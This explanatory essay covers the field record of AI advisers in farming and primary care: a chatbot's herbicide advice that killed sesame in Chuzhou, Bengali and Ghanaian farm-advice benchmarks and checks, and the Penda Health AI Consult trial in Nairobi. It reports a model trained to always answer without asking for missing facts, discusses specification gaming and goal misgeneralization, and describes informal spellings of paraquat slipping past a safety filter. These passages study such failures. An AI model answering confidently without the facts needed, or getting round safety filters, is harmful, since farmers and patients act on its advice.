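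Suppose a farmer asks what to spray on weeds, and a certain herbicide would save $50 of weeding in soybeans but destroy $1,000 worth of sesame. If 90% of the farmers who send this question grow soybeans and the rest grow sesame, recommending the herbicide to all of them gives an average result of 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $1,000, a loss of $55. Recommending hand weeding gives zero. Asking which crop it is, and recommending the herbicide only for soybeans, gives an average gain of $45. A good adviser would therefore ask, unless the extra message was more than $45 worth of trouble for the farmer. An adviser that tried only to be right as often as possible would recommend the herbicide, which has the worst average result of the three options.

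*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026), a large set of test questions in Bengali, ranks six facts by how well they separate one diagnosis from another. The crop comes first, followed by the symptom, how suddenly it appeared, how far it has spread, the growth stage and any chemicals already used. The ranking doesn't account for safety, and the chemicals already used could matter most to someone about to spray a second one.

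In *KrishokTech*, Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026) found that 30 of 200 treatment questions from Bengali-speaking farmers did not even name the crop.

### A sesame field in Chuzhou

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* reports that Wu, a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, distrusted AI at first but came to rely on an app over about a year of useful advice. When he asked it about weeds and pests, it recommended a mixture of four chemicals, including two herbicides. He sprayed the mixture on 150 mu (about 25 acres) of sesame seedlings. By the next day, both the weeds and the seedlings were dying.

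Agricultural experts said that one of the herbicides is used mainly to kill broadleaf weeds in soybean fields. Sesame is also a broadleaf plant. The English reports call this chemical "flusulfasulfaether", probably a machine translation of the Chinese name for fomesafen. The other herbicide is probably haloxyfop, which kills grasses and spares broadleaf crops. Soybeans tolerate both, so the chatbot may have given Wu a herbicide recipe meant for soybeans.

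The main error seems to have been the choice of herbicide, so the case is a poor example of a missing fact. The chatbot apparently had the name of the crop, since its plan had "sesame" in the title. A question about the age of the seedlings or the method of spraying might still have helped, because the herbicide is meant for targeted use and Wu sprayed the whole field. When Wu asked what had gone wrong, the chatbot named the right chemical as a possible cause. This is only weak evidence that the model had the relevant knowledge all along, because Wu's second question revealed that the seedlings had died.

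The evidence for the whole story is thin. Tom's Hardware relied on a machine translation of a report by CTWANT, a Taiwanese outlet. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* has the same quotations and garbled chemical names, so it probably does not confirm the story independently. Neither article names the chatbot or gives Wu's exact question or the dose. Nobody can repeat the question without these details, and a mistake in mixing remains possible.

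Wu's year of good advice was also weaker evidence than it must have seemed. If he had asked one question a week and received 50 good answers, the true rate of bad answers could still have been 6%, since at that rate the chance of 50 good answers in a row is about 5% (0.94⁵⁰). Good answers to easy questions are also weak evidence that the app's advice on herbicides was reliable. According to TechRadar, the app displayed a warning that its output might be wrong, but a warning on every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

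### How a retrieval-based adviser works

A retrieval-based chatbot searches a collection of trusted documents and writes its answer from what it finds, whereas an ordinary chatbot may answer from what it learned in training. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes a retrieval-based chatbot that the non-profit Digital Green launched in October 2023 in Kenya, where one government adviser may have to serve between 1,000 and 5,000 farmers. By the following year, about 15,000 people in four countries had used it.

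Digital Green gathers research papers, training manuals, lists of banned chemicals and transcripts of farming videos. Software cuts them into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a farmer sends a question, the system takes these steps:

1. It turns speech into text if necessary and translates the question into English.
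2. A language model works out what the farmer wants, rewrites the question using earlier messages and splits it into simpler ones.
3. The system converts the question into a vector **u** and compares it with the vector **v** of each passage. A common measure is the cosine similarity, **u**·**v** / (|**u**||**v**|), which is close to 1 for similar meanings.
4. A language model ranks the closest passages and discards irrelevant ones.
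5. A language model writes an answer from the remaining passages.
6. The system translates the answer back and can read it aloud.

Digital Green can update its chatbot's advice by changing the documents the chatbot retrieves, without retraining a model. But those documents cover farming in general and contain nothing about the farmer's own field.

Retrieval can also find advice for the wrong crop. Reza, Maria and colleagues tested a simpler keyword search with 400 deliberately difficult questions. For 146 of them (36.5%), the top five passages included one about a different crop. Adding the correct crop to the search reduced the number only to 121. A filter that removed passages about other crops then eliminated every case it could detect, but a manual check of 30 result lists found four that still mentioned crops missing from the filter's list of names.

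Developers have several ways to obtain the facts that a question leaves out. Farmer.Chat has new users pick a crop from a menu. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp adviser that automatically adds the farmer's crop, location and past week of conversation to each question, and also uses sensor readings. *AgroAskAI* (2025) describes one that asks for a location if it finds none. Stored details save the farmer typing, but they may describe the wrong farm when someone asks on another farmer's behalf. In Kenya, lead farmers each support 15 to 30 others and use Farmer.Chat to answer those farmers' questions.

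Farmer.Chat also suggests follow-up questions that the farmer can send with one tap. The suggestions appear after the first answer, so they cannot stop a farmer from acting on it. Many first questions are vague. A language model rated only 53% of messages from the most active users as clear, and one message in the study read "Coffee spraying".

### How often the advice is wrong

Early warnings came from individual examples rather than error rates. *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), a university press release, describes a study in *Nature Food* that tested ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on questions from African farming. ChatGPT gave ambiguous advice about pesticides for fall armyworm, a maize pest. It also told Nigerian cassava growers to apply herbicide at the wrong time, which would damage the crop. Both models are now long out of date.

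Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues report that Farmer.Chat answered about 75% of questions, and that nearly 80% of its answers were highly faithful to the passages it had retrieved. Faithfulness here means agreement with those passages, so an answer that accurately repeated advice for the wrong growth stage would still be rated highly faithful.

In a later study, *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) compared AI answers to questions from farmers in Bihar, India, with facts that agronomists had checked. They split each expert answer into single facts, such as the dose and timing of one fertilizer application. Recall is the share of these facts that appear in the model's answer, and precision is the share of the model's facts that appear in the expert's list.

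On the test questions, GPT-4o Mini had a recall of 26.2% and a precision of 64.3%. Further training on about 12,000 expert-checked answers raised recall to 50.3%, meaning the model covered more of what the experts thought a farmer needed, but lowered precision to 53.3%. Agronomists who compared answers without knowing their source preferred the trained model's answers in 203 of 308 cases. A true statement lowers precision if the expert left it out, so a precision of 53.3% does not mean that nearly half of the model's statements were false.

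Direct contradictions of the experts are a better guide to danger. Across 200 questions about pesticides, the researchers found a contradiction rate of 3.2% for ordinary models and 1.4% for trained ones. A second model had rewritten the trained models' answers for farmers before they were scored. These rates amount to about six contradictions for the ordinary models and three for the trained ones, too few to show that the training made the advice safer.

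The Bengali benchmark is stricter about chemicals, counting an answer as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all match a government publication. Reza, Nimi and Shahid gave each model 346 treatment questions, first without and then with the passage that contained the answer. "Unsupported" here means that the model recommended a chemical or dose that was not in the source. In most of the remaining cases, the model left out something the farmer needed.

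| Model | Question alone: correct | Question alone: unsupported | With the passage: correct | With the passage: unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 43.6% | 15.9% | 51.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 38.7% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.9% | 9.5% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13.3% | 2.0% | 41.3% | 4.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% | 5.5% |

The passage helped every model give more correct answers, but none had a rate of unsupported advice below 4%. Without the passage, Qwen and LLaMA gave little unsupported advice, mainly because they seldom recommended anything specific. With it, they made more recommendations, including more unsupported ones. The scoring is harsh, since naming the active ingredient instead of the product counts as a mistake. Stronger models would probably do better, although a cheap public service may not use them.

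### Language and dialect

Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues found that Farmer.Chat gave worse answers when it worked directly in the farmer's language than when it translated the question into English and the answer back. But current translation systems struggle with local dialects. If the translation changes the name of a disease, every later step will work on the wrong question.

The Bengali benchmark includes each kind of question in standard Bengali and five regional dialects, with chemical names and numbers unchanged. Its main results combine all six, so they do not show how much less accurate the answers would be for a speaker of Sylheti, for example. A language model wrote the dialect versions, which may be tidier than real messages. To test real ones, the researchers collected 1,000 questions from interviews, Facebook groups and a farming website. On 350 of these, 38.3% of Gemini's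 answers contained a number that the reference did not support.

Reza, Maria and colleagues tested a safety filter on 85 dangerous requests they had written in indirect wording or informal spellings, such as "parakwat" for the weedkiller paraquat. The filter recognized only formal English and Bengali script, and it stopped one request. After the researchers added a step that converts such spellings to standard terms, it stopped all 85 and none of 15 harmless questions. Because the researchers wrote the test themselves, farmers' own spellings would probably get past the improved filter more often. The original filter's failure is still a clear case of distribution shift, and testing in formal Bengali would not have revealed it.

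### Whether models ask

In *MIRAGE*, Dongre, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could choose correctly between answering and asking for more information at a point in a conversation. The conversations came from Ask Extension, an American service in which experts answer questions from gardeners and small farmers. GPT-4o, the best of six models, chose correctly 63% of the time, and 65.5% when told to reason step by step first.

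A simple rule that was given a list of the missing facts chose correctly 98% of the time, which is unsurprising because the researchers defined the correct choice by whether an essential fact was missing. A basic statistical classifier that they trained on the task without such a list is a more informative comparison. It reached about 70%, more than GPT-4o, although it presumably had far less agricultural knowledge. So part of GPT-4o's shortfall may come from predicting poorly when experts would ask for more information, not from lacking that knowledge. But the classifier could also have scored higher just by learning how often the experts asked.

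Models did much worse at asking for missing facts in Bengali. Reza, Nimi and Shahid gave them 272 questions that left out essential facts, where the right response was to ask for the most useful missing fact. GPT-OSS-120B did so 21% of the time, Gemini 20%, and Qwen and LLaMA about 1%. The researchers scored responses against fixed templates, so a model that asked a different sensible question may have received no credit.

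The researchers also trained a small model, KrishokChat-4B, on examples that always contained an answer. It was the best of the six models at answering general farming questions without a source passage, but it asked for a missing fact in none of the 272 cases. They suspect that the training taught it to always answer. The evidence is incomplete because they did not report how often the model asked before this training.

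### Checks in Bangladesh and Ghana

Some developers no longer let the language model decide whether to answer. In KrishokTech, built in Bangladesh, separate software makes that decision. It refers dangerous requests to a telephone helpline. If a farmer asks for a treatment without naming a crop, it offers a list of crops. If the farmer names one crop and sends a photograph of another, it withholds chemical advice until the farmer says which is right. After the model drafts an answer, a final check compares every dose with the retrieved passages and the official range, and deletes any sentence that fails.

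The parts worked well in separate tests. The software stopped all 30 questions that named no crop and let the other 170 through. Reza, Maria and colleagues also inserted 118 wrong doses into correct answers, and the final check caught 114 without rejecting any of the 38 originals. But the system requires only the crop, not the growth stage or soil, and the final check covers only doses. The researchers did not measure what farmers did with the advice or what happened to their crops.

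In *Pezego-HITL*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) added a database of registered pesticides and a human reviewer to farm advice software in Ghana. The software turns a farmer's report into a database search, drafts advice, and checks that the pesticide is registered and suits the growth stage, and that the dose is within the limits. An agricultural officer then approves or edits the draft. The system can reuse advice that officers have already approved for a very similar case.

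On 1,240 simulated cases, a language model on its own followed the pesticide rules 62% of the time. Letting it search ordinary documents raised this to 71%, and letting it search the database raised it to 83%. Automatic criticism and rewriting brought it to 89%, and reusing approved advice brought it to 94%. Another language model did the scoring. In a comparison with officers' judgements, it flagged 16 of the 19 reports that officers had substantially corrected, so it would have counted some bad advice as compliant.

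The officers' corrections are more direct evidence. In training sessions, they reviewed 135 draft reports and accepted 116 without changing the substance. Of the 19 they corrected, 16 needed changes to the choice or dose of pesticide, though some of these changes only added a local brand name or a dilution rate. No independent expert checked the 116 they accepted. Officers in the pilot support an average of about 1,500 farmers each, and a tired officer may approve a plausible draft too quickly. The training sessions could not show how often that would happen in a busy season.

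The Ghanaian check comes closest to addressing the reported error in Chuzhou. A register that lists the crops each product suits could have blocked the recommendation, if somebody had entered sesame correctly. Asking for the crop's name would have changed nothing, and a dose limit might have allowed a normal dose of the wrong herbicide.

### Three explanations for a fluent wrong answer

The model may lack knowledge of agronomy, or it may have that knowledge but lack facts about the farm or the local rules. It may also have learned in training to satisfy the person asking, so that it answers even when it could detect that a fact is missing. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same answer.

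There is good evidence that missing local data matters. In the Bengali test, supplying the right passage raised the share of correct treatments by 8 to 28 percentage points for the five models in the table. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues found that basic advice about plant nutrients carried over between countries, while pests, approved pesticides and planting dates did not. But local facts help only if the model uses them. When Dongre and colleagues added the location and date to photographs of plants and pests, GPT-4.1's accuracy in identifying them rose by only 1.6 percentage points.

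In the same test, GPT-4.1 identified only 43.9% of the subjects in the main set of questions, which suggests that it lacked knowledge. A model can also answer wrongly because it fails to express knowledge it has. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the training they gave the models worked partly by drawing out facts the models already contained.

The evidence for a learned tendency to answer is suggestive but weaker. KrishokChat-4B never asked for a missing fact, but this could have been simply because no training example showed a question as the right response. By the four-question test for field cases, that would make the result a candidate for goal misgeneralization. If raters had rewarded confident guesses, it would instead be specification gaming. The language model Gopher made the opposite mistake, asking a needless question before adding 6 and 2, after seeing only examples that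 included a question.

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by testing the same model in three ways on a farmer's question that leaves out one essential fact. The table gives the result to expect if only one explanation is true.

| Test | The model lacks the agronomy | The model lacks only the local fact | The model has learned to answer regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which facts the advice depends on | Omits the essential one | Names it | Names it |
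| Send the farmer's original question | Answers | Asks for the fact | Answers |
| Send the question with the fact included | Often still wrong | Right | Right |

If a model names the growth stage as essential when asked, but recommends a spray without asking for it, its problem goes beyond missing knowledge. To find the cause, researchers could train copies of one model on data with different shares of examples in which the right response is a question. Reza, Nimi and Shahid did not run that experiment. For the Chuzhou case, researchers could ask the same chatbot in several new conversations whether the herbicide is safe on sesame. If it reliably answered no, ignorance would be a poor explanation for the mixture it gave Wu.

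### Harvests

The evaluations of Farmer.Chat, KrishokTech and the Ghanaian system did not compare users' harvests with those of similar farmers who lacked the tool. In a telephone survey of 20 Farmer.Chat users, five mentioned its help with matters such as yields and pests. In Ghana, most of 36 farmers thought the app had saved most of their crop. But farmers can't easily know what would have happened without the advice, and those who had a bad experience may have stopped using the app before anyone surveyed them.

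Researchers can measure the benefits of farm advice, but rare disasters are harder to study. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues cite a finding that text-message reminders raised sugarcane yields in Kenya by 8%, so even simple advice can have a detectable effect. If bad advice destroyed the crop of one user in 1,000 each season, a service with 15,000 users would cause about 15 such losses a season, but a one-season trial of 1,000 farmers would have a 37% chance of including none. To find these losses, a service could phone everyone who received pesticide advice a week or two later and ask how the plants were doing.

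## Sound advice without better outcomes: the Nairobi clinic trial

Researchers who evaluated the farm chatbots checked the advice but not the harvests. At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians used a language model tool called AI Consult, researchers also checked what happened to the patients. Physicians judged most of the tool's advice that they reviewed to be sound, and they rated clinicians' notes more highly when the clinicians had the tool. But a randomized trial did not find that patients did better when their clinicians had it.

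### From the notes to the patient

A model failure is a wrong output from a model that had the information it needed to give a right one. A system failure occurs when the people, equipment or rules around a model keep it from getting that information, or keep a good output from helping anyone. Most of the problems in the Thai eye clinics were system failures.

AI Consult can prevent harm only if four things happen:

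1. The clinician writes down the facts that reveal the problem.
2. The model notices the problem and suggests a suitable remedy.
3. The clinician reads the suggestion and acts on it.
4. The patient gets the better treatment, and it changes the course of the illness.

Suppose, as an invented example, that clinicians make 100 errors and the notes contain the facts needed to catch 80 of them. The model catches 64 of those 80, clinicians act on 32 of the warnings, and the corrections change the outcome for eight patients. A model may therefore catch four in five detectable errors and still help few people.

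*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes incident reports from Penda that show failures at several of these steps. An infant came to a clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the tool produced several red alerts that recommended checking the breathing and giving oxygen. The infant died. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, which did not reliably appear on the screen that early in the rollout. In another case, the tool did not suggest an alternative to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. This was a model failure if the notes mentioned the pregnancy. In other cases, the clinician never entered the necessary detail.

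### How AI Consult works

Penda introduced the tool in February 2024 as a button that clinicians could click for advice. Use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). But clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar. This is a weakness because the clinicians who would benefit most from a second opinion, those who are confident but wrong, see little reason to ask for one.

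The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs automatically whenever a clinician types in one of five parts of the electronic record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and then moves on. The software sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. A long prompt describes Penda's clinics, summarizes Kenyan guidelines and gives examples of good and bad entries. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

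- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

Clinicians can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. Penda had to choose carefully what counted as red, because clinicians soon ignore a tool that constantly interrupts them. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. Incomplete patient histories also did in early tests, but Penda relaxed that rule because acting on every such alert would have required too large a change in how clinicians worked.

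NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example of the tool working as intended. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

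### How physicians counted errors

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random selection of about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The panel scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

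These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, which implies that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. For diagnosis, the rates were about 35% and 29%. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary on the study, warns that such high error rates without the tool may have inflated the reductions.

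The physicians often disagreed with each other. Two of them independently rated 1,387 visits, and their agreement on treatment errors had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Since about half of all visits had errors, two physicians agreed on whether there was one roughly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Random disagreement would obscure a real difference between the groups rather than create one. A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study), so their care might have looked better partly because they described it more fully.

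The effect also depended on management. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and ran the tool silently in the comparison group to get the same figure. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians with the tool were mostly missing or ignoring the alerts. Penda then sped up the tool, coached clinicians and showed each one how they ranked against colleagues. The figure fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 4% during the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards.

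Coaching clinicians to clear alerts creates a risk that they will turn an alert from red to green by improving the record without improving the care, much as a pupil with a chatbot can raise a practice score without learning. When Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the visits, it found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while physicians found 13% fewer. They suggest that this difference may be an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians had spent weeks writing notes that satisfied one language model, and a similar model was now grading them, so the physicians' smaller figure is safer to use.

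Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call. Clinicians made treatment errors in half of all visits, so these low percentages suggest that most errors probably made little difference within a week. Whether patients seek care elsewhere is also an imperfect measure of quality. Those who received inappropriate medication were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medication.

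### The randomized trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran their trial at 16 Penda clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the main analysis. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and at least two physicians reviewed each reported event. None of them knew which officers had the tool.

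Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The odds of failure, which are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one, were therefore about 8% higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.08). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, they were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment reverses the direction of the difference, but neither result is statistically significant. NPR reported a 23% decrease, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) gave the two percentages.

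#### Why the two comparisons disagree

The researchers randomized officers, not patients, and the two groups of officers saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as sicker patients, the unadjusted comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

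This table uses the real patient numbers from those two clinics but invented failure rates, in which the tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic.

| Clinic | Patients without the tool | Failures without it | Patients with the tool | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 4% | 1,088 | 3% |
| Pipeline | 585 | 1% | 90 | 0.75% |
| Both together | 986 | 2.2% | 1,178 | 2.8% |

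Combining the clinics makes a helpful tool look harmful, because most of the patients seen with the tool were at the clinic with more failures. The adjusted analysis avoids this by comparing patients mainly within the same clinic. It also accounts for differences between officers, which may also have changed the estimate.

In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This supports the adjusted result, but it is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the estimate for a clinic with few failures tends to point in the same direction as that average.

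#### Why a modest benefit remains possible

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Very few tools that only give advice could be expected to achieve that. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit or a large harm is therefore unlikely, but a useful benefit is quite possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

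Even a small benefit might justify the tool's cost. At four cents per patient, the model's fees for 1,000 patients come to $40. If the tool prevented five failures among them, each would cost $8 to prevent, before counting software and staff. A health ministry could reasonably pay that, but the trial does not establish that the tool prevents any failures.

Rare harms are also hard to rule out. In the trial, 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or went to hospital. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, but the numbers are too small to show that the tool is as safe as ordinary care.

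### What clinicians did with the alerts

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. They were neutral about 40 and considered 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, the officers had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified cases. The panel evidently thought that officers who followed only part of the advice had often left out something important.

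This looks like a system failure, since the model usually gave good advice and the officers did not fully use it, perhaps for practical reasons. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. The physicians on the panel judged each case without patients waiting. Njeri also said that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though seldom wrong.

Reviewing the red alerts also shows only part of the model's performance, because it leaves out the problems the model missed. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red rating for treatment, 54% of those that ended yellow and 34% of those that ended green. The ratings were clearly informative, but some of the errors in green-rated visits must have been model failures. Physicians disagreed so often that it is hard to estimate how many.

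Clinicians are supposed to filter out the model's mistakes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers the older version with the button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians adopted at least part of that advice in 67 of the 115 visits (58%). By the researchers' count, they took up only 22% of the beneficial advice, or about 25% if only the visits in which reviewers identified helpful guidance are counted.

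Reluctance to change a plan could explain both figures, without clinicians preferring bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician "adopts" such advice by leaving the plan unchanged, whereas beneficial advice usually requires changing it. If this is the explanation, clinicians provide little protection against mistakes they share with the model.

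### Whether better notes meant better care

In the trial, physicians reviewed 2,000 records without knowing who had the tool. With the tool, the odds of being rated appropriate were 74% higher for diagnoses and 71% higher for treatment plans. These ratings, a proxy for good care, rose while the outcome did not measurably change.

The notes may have improved more than the care. The software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, which could raise a reviewer's opinion without changing what the patient received. Specific decisions changed little. Among patients with a high fever, for example, officers handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it, a difference well within chance. There were also no significant differences in starting treatment for high blood pressure or referring malnourished children. But some of these groups were small,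 and the tool did change some treatment, since officers with it prescribed antibiotics worth about 15 cents less per patient.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility more directly at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient, drafted a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined and treated the same patient, then rated both plans without being told which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

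The physicians who had examined the patients found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered this by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 selected patients found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. For the same patients, the examining physicians found a drop of four points, which could also be chance.

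Laboratory tests gave the revised plans little support either. The feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one of each was positive. It also led them to drop 31 malaria tests, one of which would have been positive. In that case the model had correctly advised making sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug.

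The Kano study is good evidence that people who read notes and people who meet patients can judge the same advice differently, but it does not prove that the readers are wrong. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic doctors valued extra treatment more highly than the physicians did. The academic doctors may have been thinking of strokes years later, while the physicians may have doubted that the patients would keep taking the pills. Neither a consultation nor a 14-day follow-up can show which group was right.

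Agweyu and colleagues offer several explanations for the Nairobi result that do not require the better notes to be an illusion:

- Many patients in primary care have illnesses that get better on their own, so correcting an error often changes nothing that a phone call two weeks later would detect.
- Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback, which left less room for improvement.
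- Officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other.
- Officers could ignore the advice, and the trial added no incentives to follow it.

The earlier study may support the third explanation. The trial began in the same network four days after that study ended, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used the tool until that week. In the earlier study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes. If officers kept those habits after losing the tool, the trial would understate its benefit.

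The ratings probably overstate how much care improved, and the outcome was too rare and measured too early for the trial to detect the actual improvement. This differs from the Turkish school, where practice scores rose but exam scores fell. In Nairobi, the best estimate is that outcomes improved along with the ratings, but the trial was too small to tell whether that change in outcomes was real.

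### A model trained elsewhere

In the study of the older version, physicians judged that 99% of its responses fitted local guidelines, even though GPT-4o learned mostly from text written in richer countries and might have given advice better suited to an American hospital than a Kenyan clinic.

Some of the tool's mistakes involved local conditions and usage. It treated an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It sometimes suggested tests that the clinics did not have. A few sentences in a prompt can correct mistakes like these, so they are much easier to fix than an X-ray model's poor ranking of patients. Penda's later prompt included local guidelines and conditions, but some clinicians still asked for advice closer to Kenyan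 practice.

The model remained largely competent despite the distribution shift, so such models need not fail in Kenya, at least in clinics like these. Its mistakes show no sign of an unintended goal. But no one ran the same tool in a rich country for comparison, so the results do not rule out that it performed worse in Kenya than it would have there.

The physicians who approved 92% of the red alerts also worked from records. In Kano, the model's suggestions were compared with the plan of a physician who had examined the patient, and only 53% of the suggested changes would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. Giving the model that physician's observations helped only a little. The two percentages are not comparable because the tools, staff and standards differed, but the approval rate at Penda might have been lower if the reviewing physicians had examined the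 patients themselves.

Penda is also an unusually favourable place to test such a tool. Its urban clinics have electronic records, laboratories and pharmacies on site, and earlier automatic reminders had helped to raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Clinicians in a rural public clinic may make more errors for the tool to catch, so it could do more good there. But the model cannot process notes kept on paper, and clinicians cannot follow its advice to prescribe a drug that is out of stock.

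## What field failures can show about more capable AI

AI Consult stayed largely competent in Nairobi, but models for leaves and cervical photographs lost much of their accuracy when the background or the camera changed. It is tempting to treat such losses as an early warning about far more capable systems. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. These systems fitted their training data and failed elsewhere.
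2. They failed because the data left the learned rule undetermined, which is also what causes goal misgeneralization.
3. This cause persists as AI systems become more capable.

If all three premises are true, the field failures are evidence that advanced AI will misgeneralize goals. But each premise faces a serious objection, and the argument does not establish how strong the evidence is.

### Failures of models and failures around them

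Many of the field failures had causes such as a badly chosen threshold, a slow connection or a hurried clinician, and those failures are not evidence about what models learn. The table applies the four-question test to each case. A case with four clear yeses would be goal misgeneralization.

| Case | Did competence survive? | Was the feedback correct? | Does one unintended goal fit? | Could it have done the intended thing? | Verdict |
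|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis software at an unsuitable threshold | Yes | Probably | No sign | Yes | Wrong threshold |
| Tuberculosis software, people with past tuberculosis | Partly | Probably | No sign | Partly | Capability failure |
| Tuberculosis software, advanced HIV in Maputo | Unclear | Probably | No sign | Perhaps not from an X-ray | Unresolved |
| Retina software in Thai clinics | Yes | Probably | No sign | Yes | System failure, made worse by a strict image check |
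| Retina software on handheld photographs in India | No | Probably | No sign | Unclear | Capability failure |
| Cervical software on new cameras | No | Probably | No sign | After retraining | Capability failure |
| Leaf models on outside photographs | Mostly not | Yes | Unknown | Unclear | Capability failure, perhaps from a shortcut |
| Cassava app, mild symptoms | Partly | Yes | No sign | Partly | Capability failure |
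| Plain chatbot in Turkey | Yes | Unknown | No sign | Yes, with a better prompt | Poor prompt and misleading measure |
| Herbicide advice in Chuzhou | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Too little evidence |
| Bengali farm model that never asked for facts | Yes | Yes, but incomplete | Possibly | Unknown | Candidate for goal misgeneralization |
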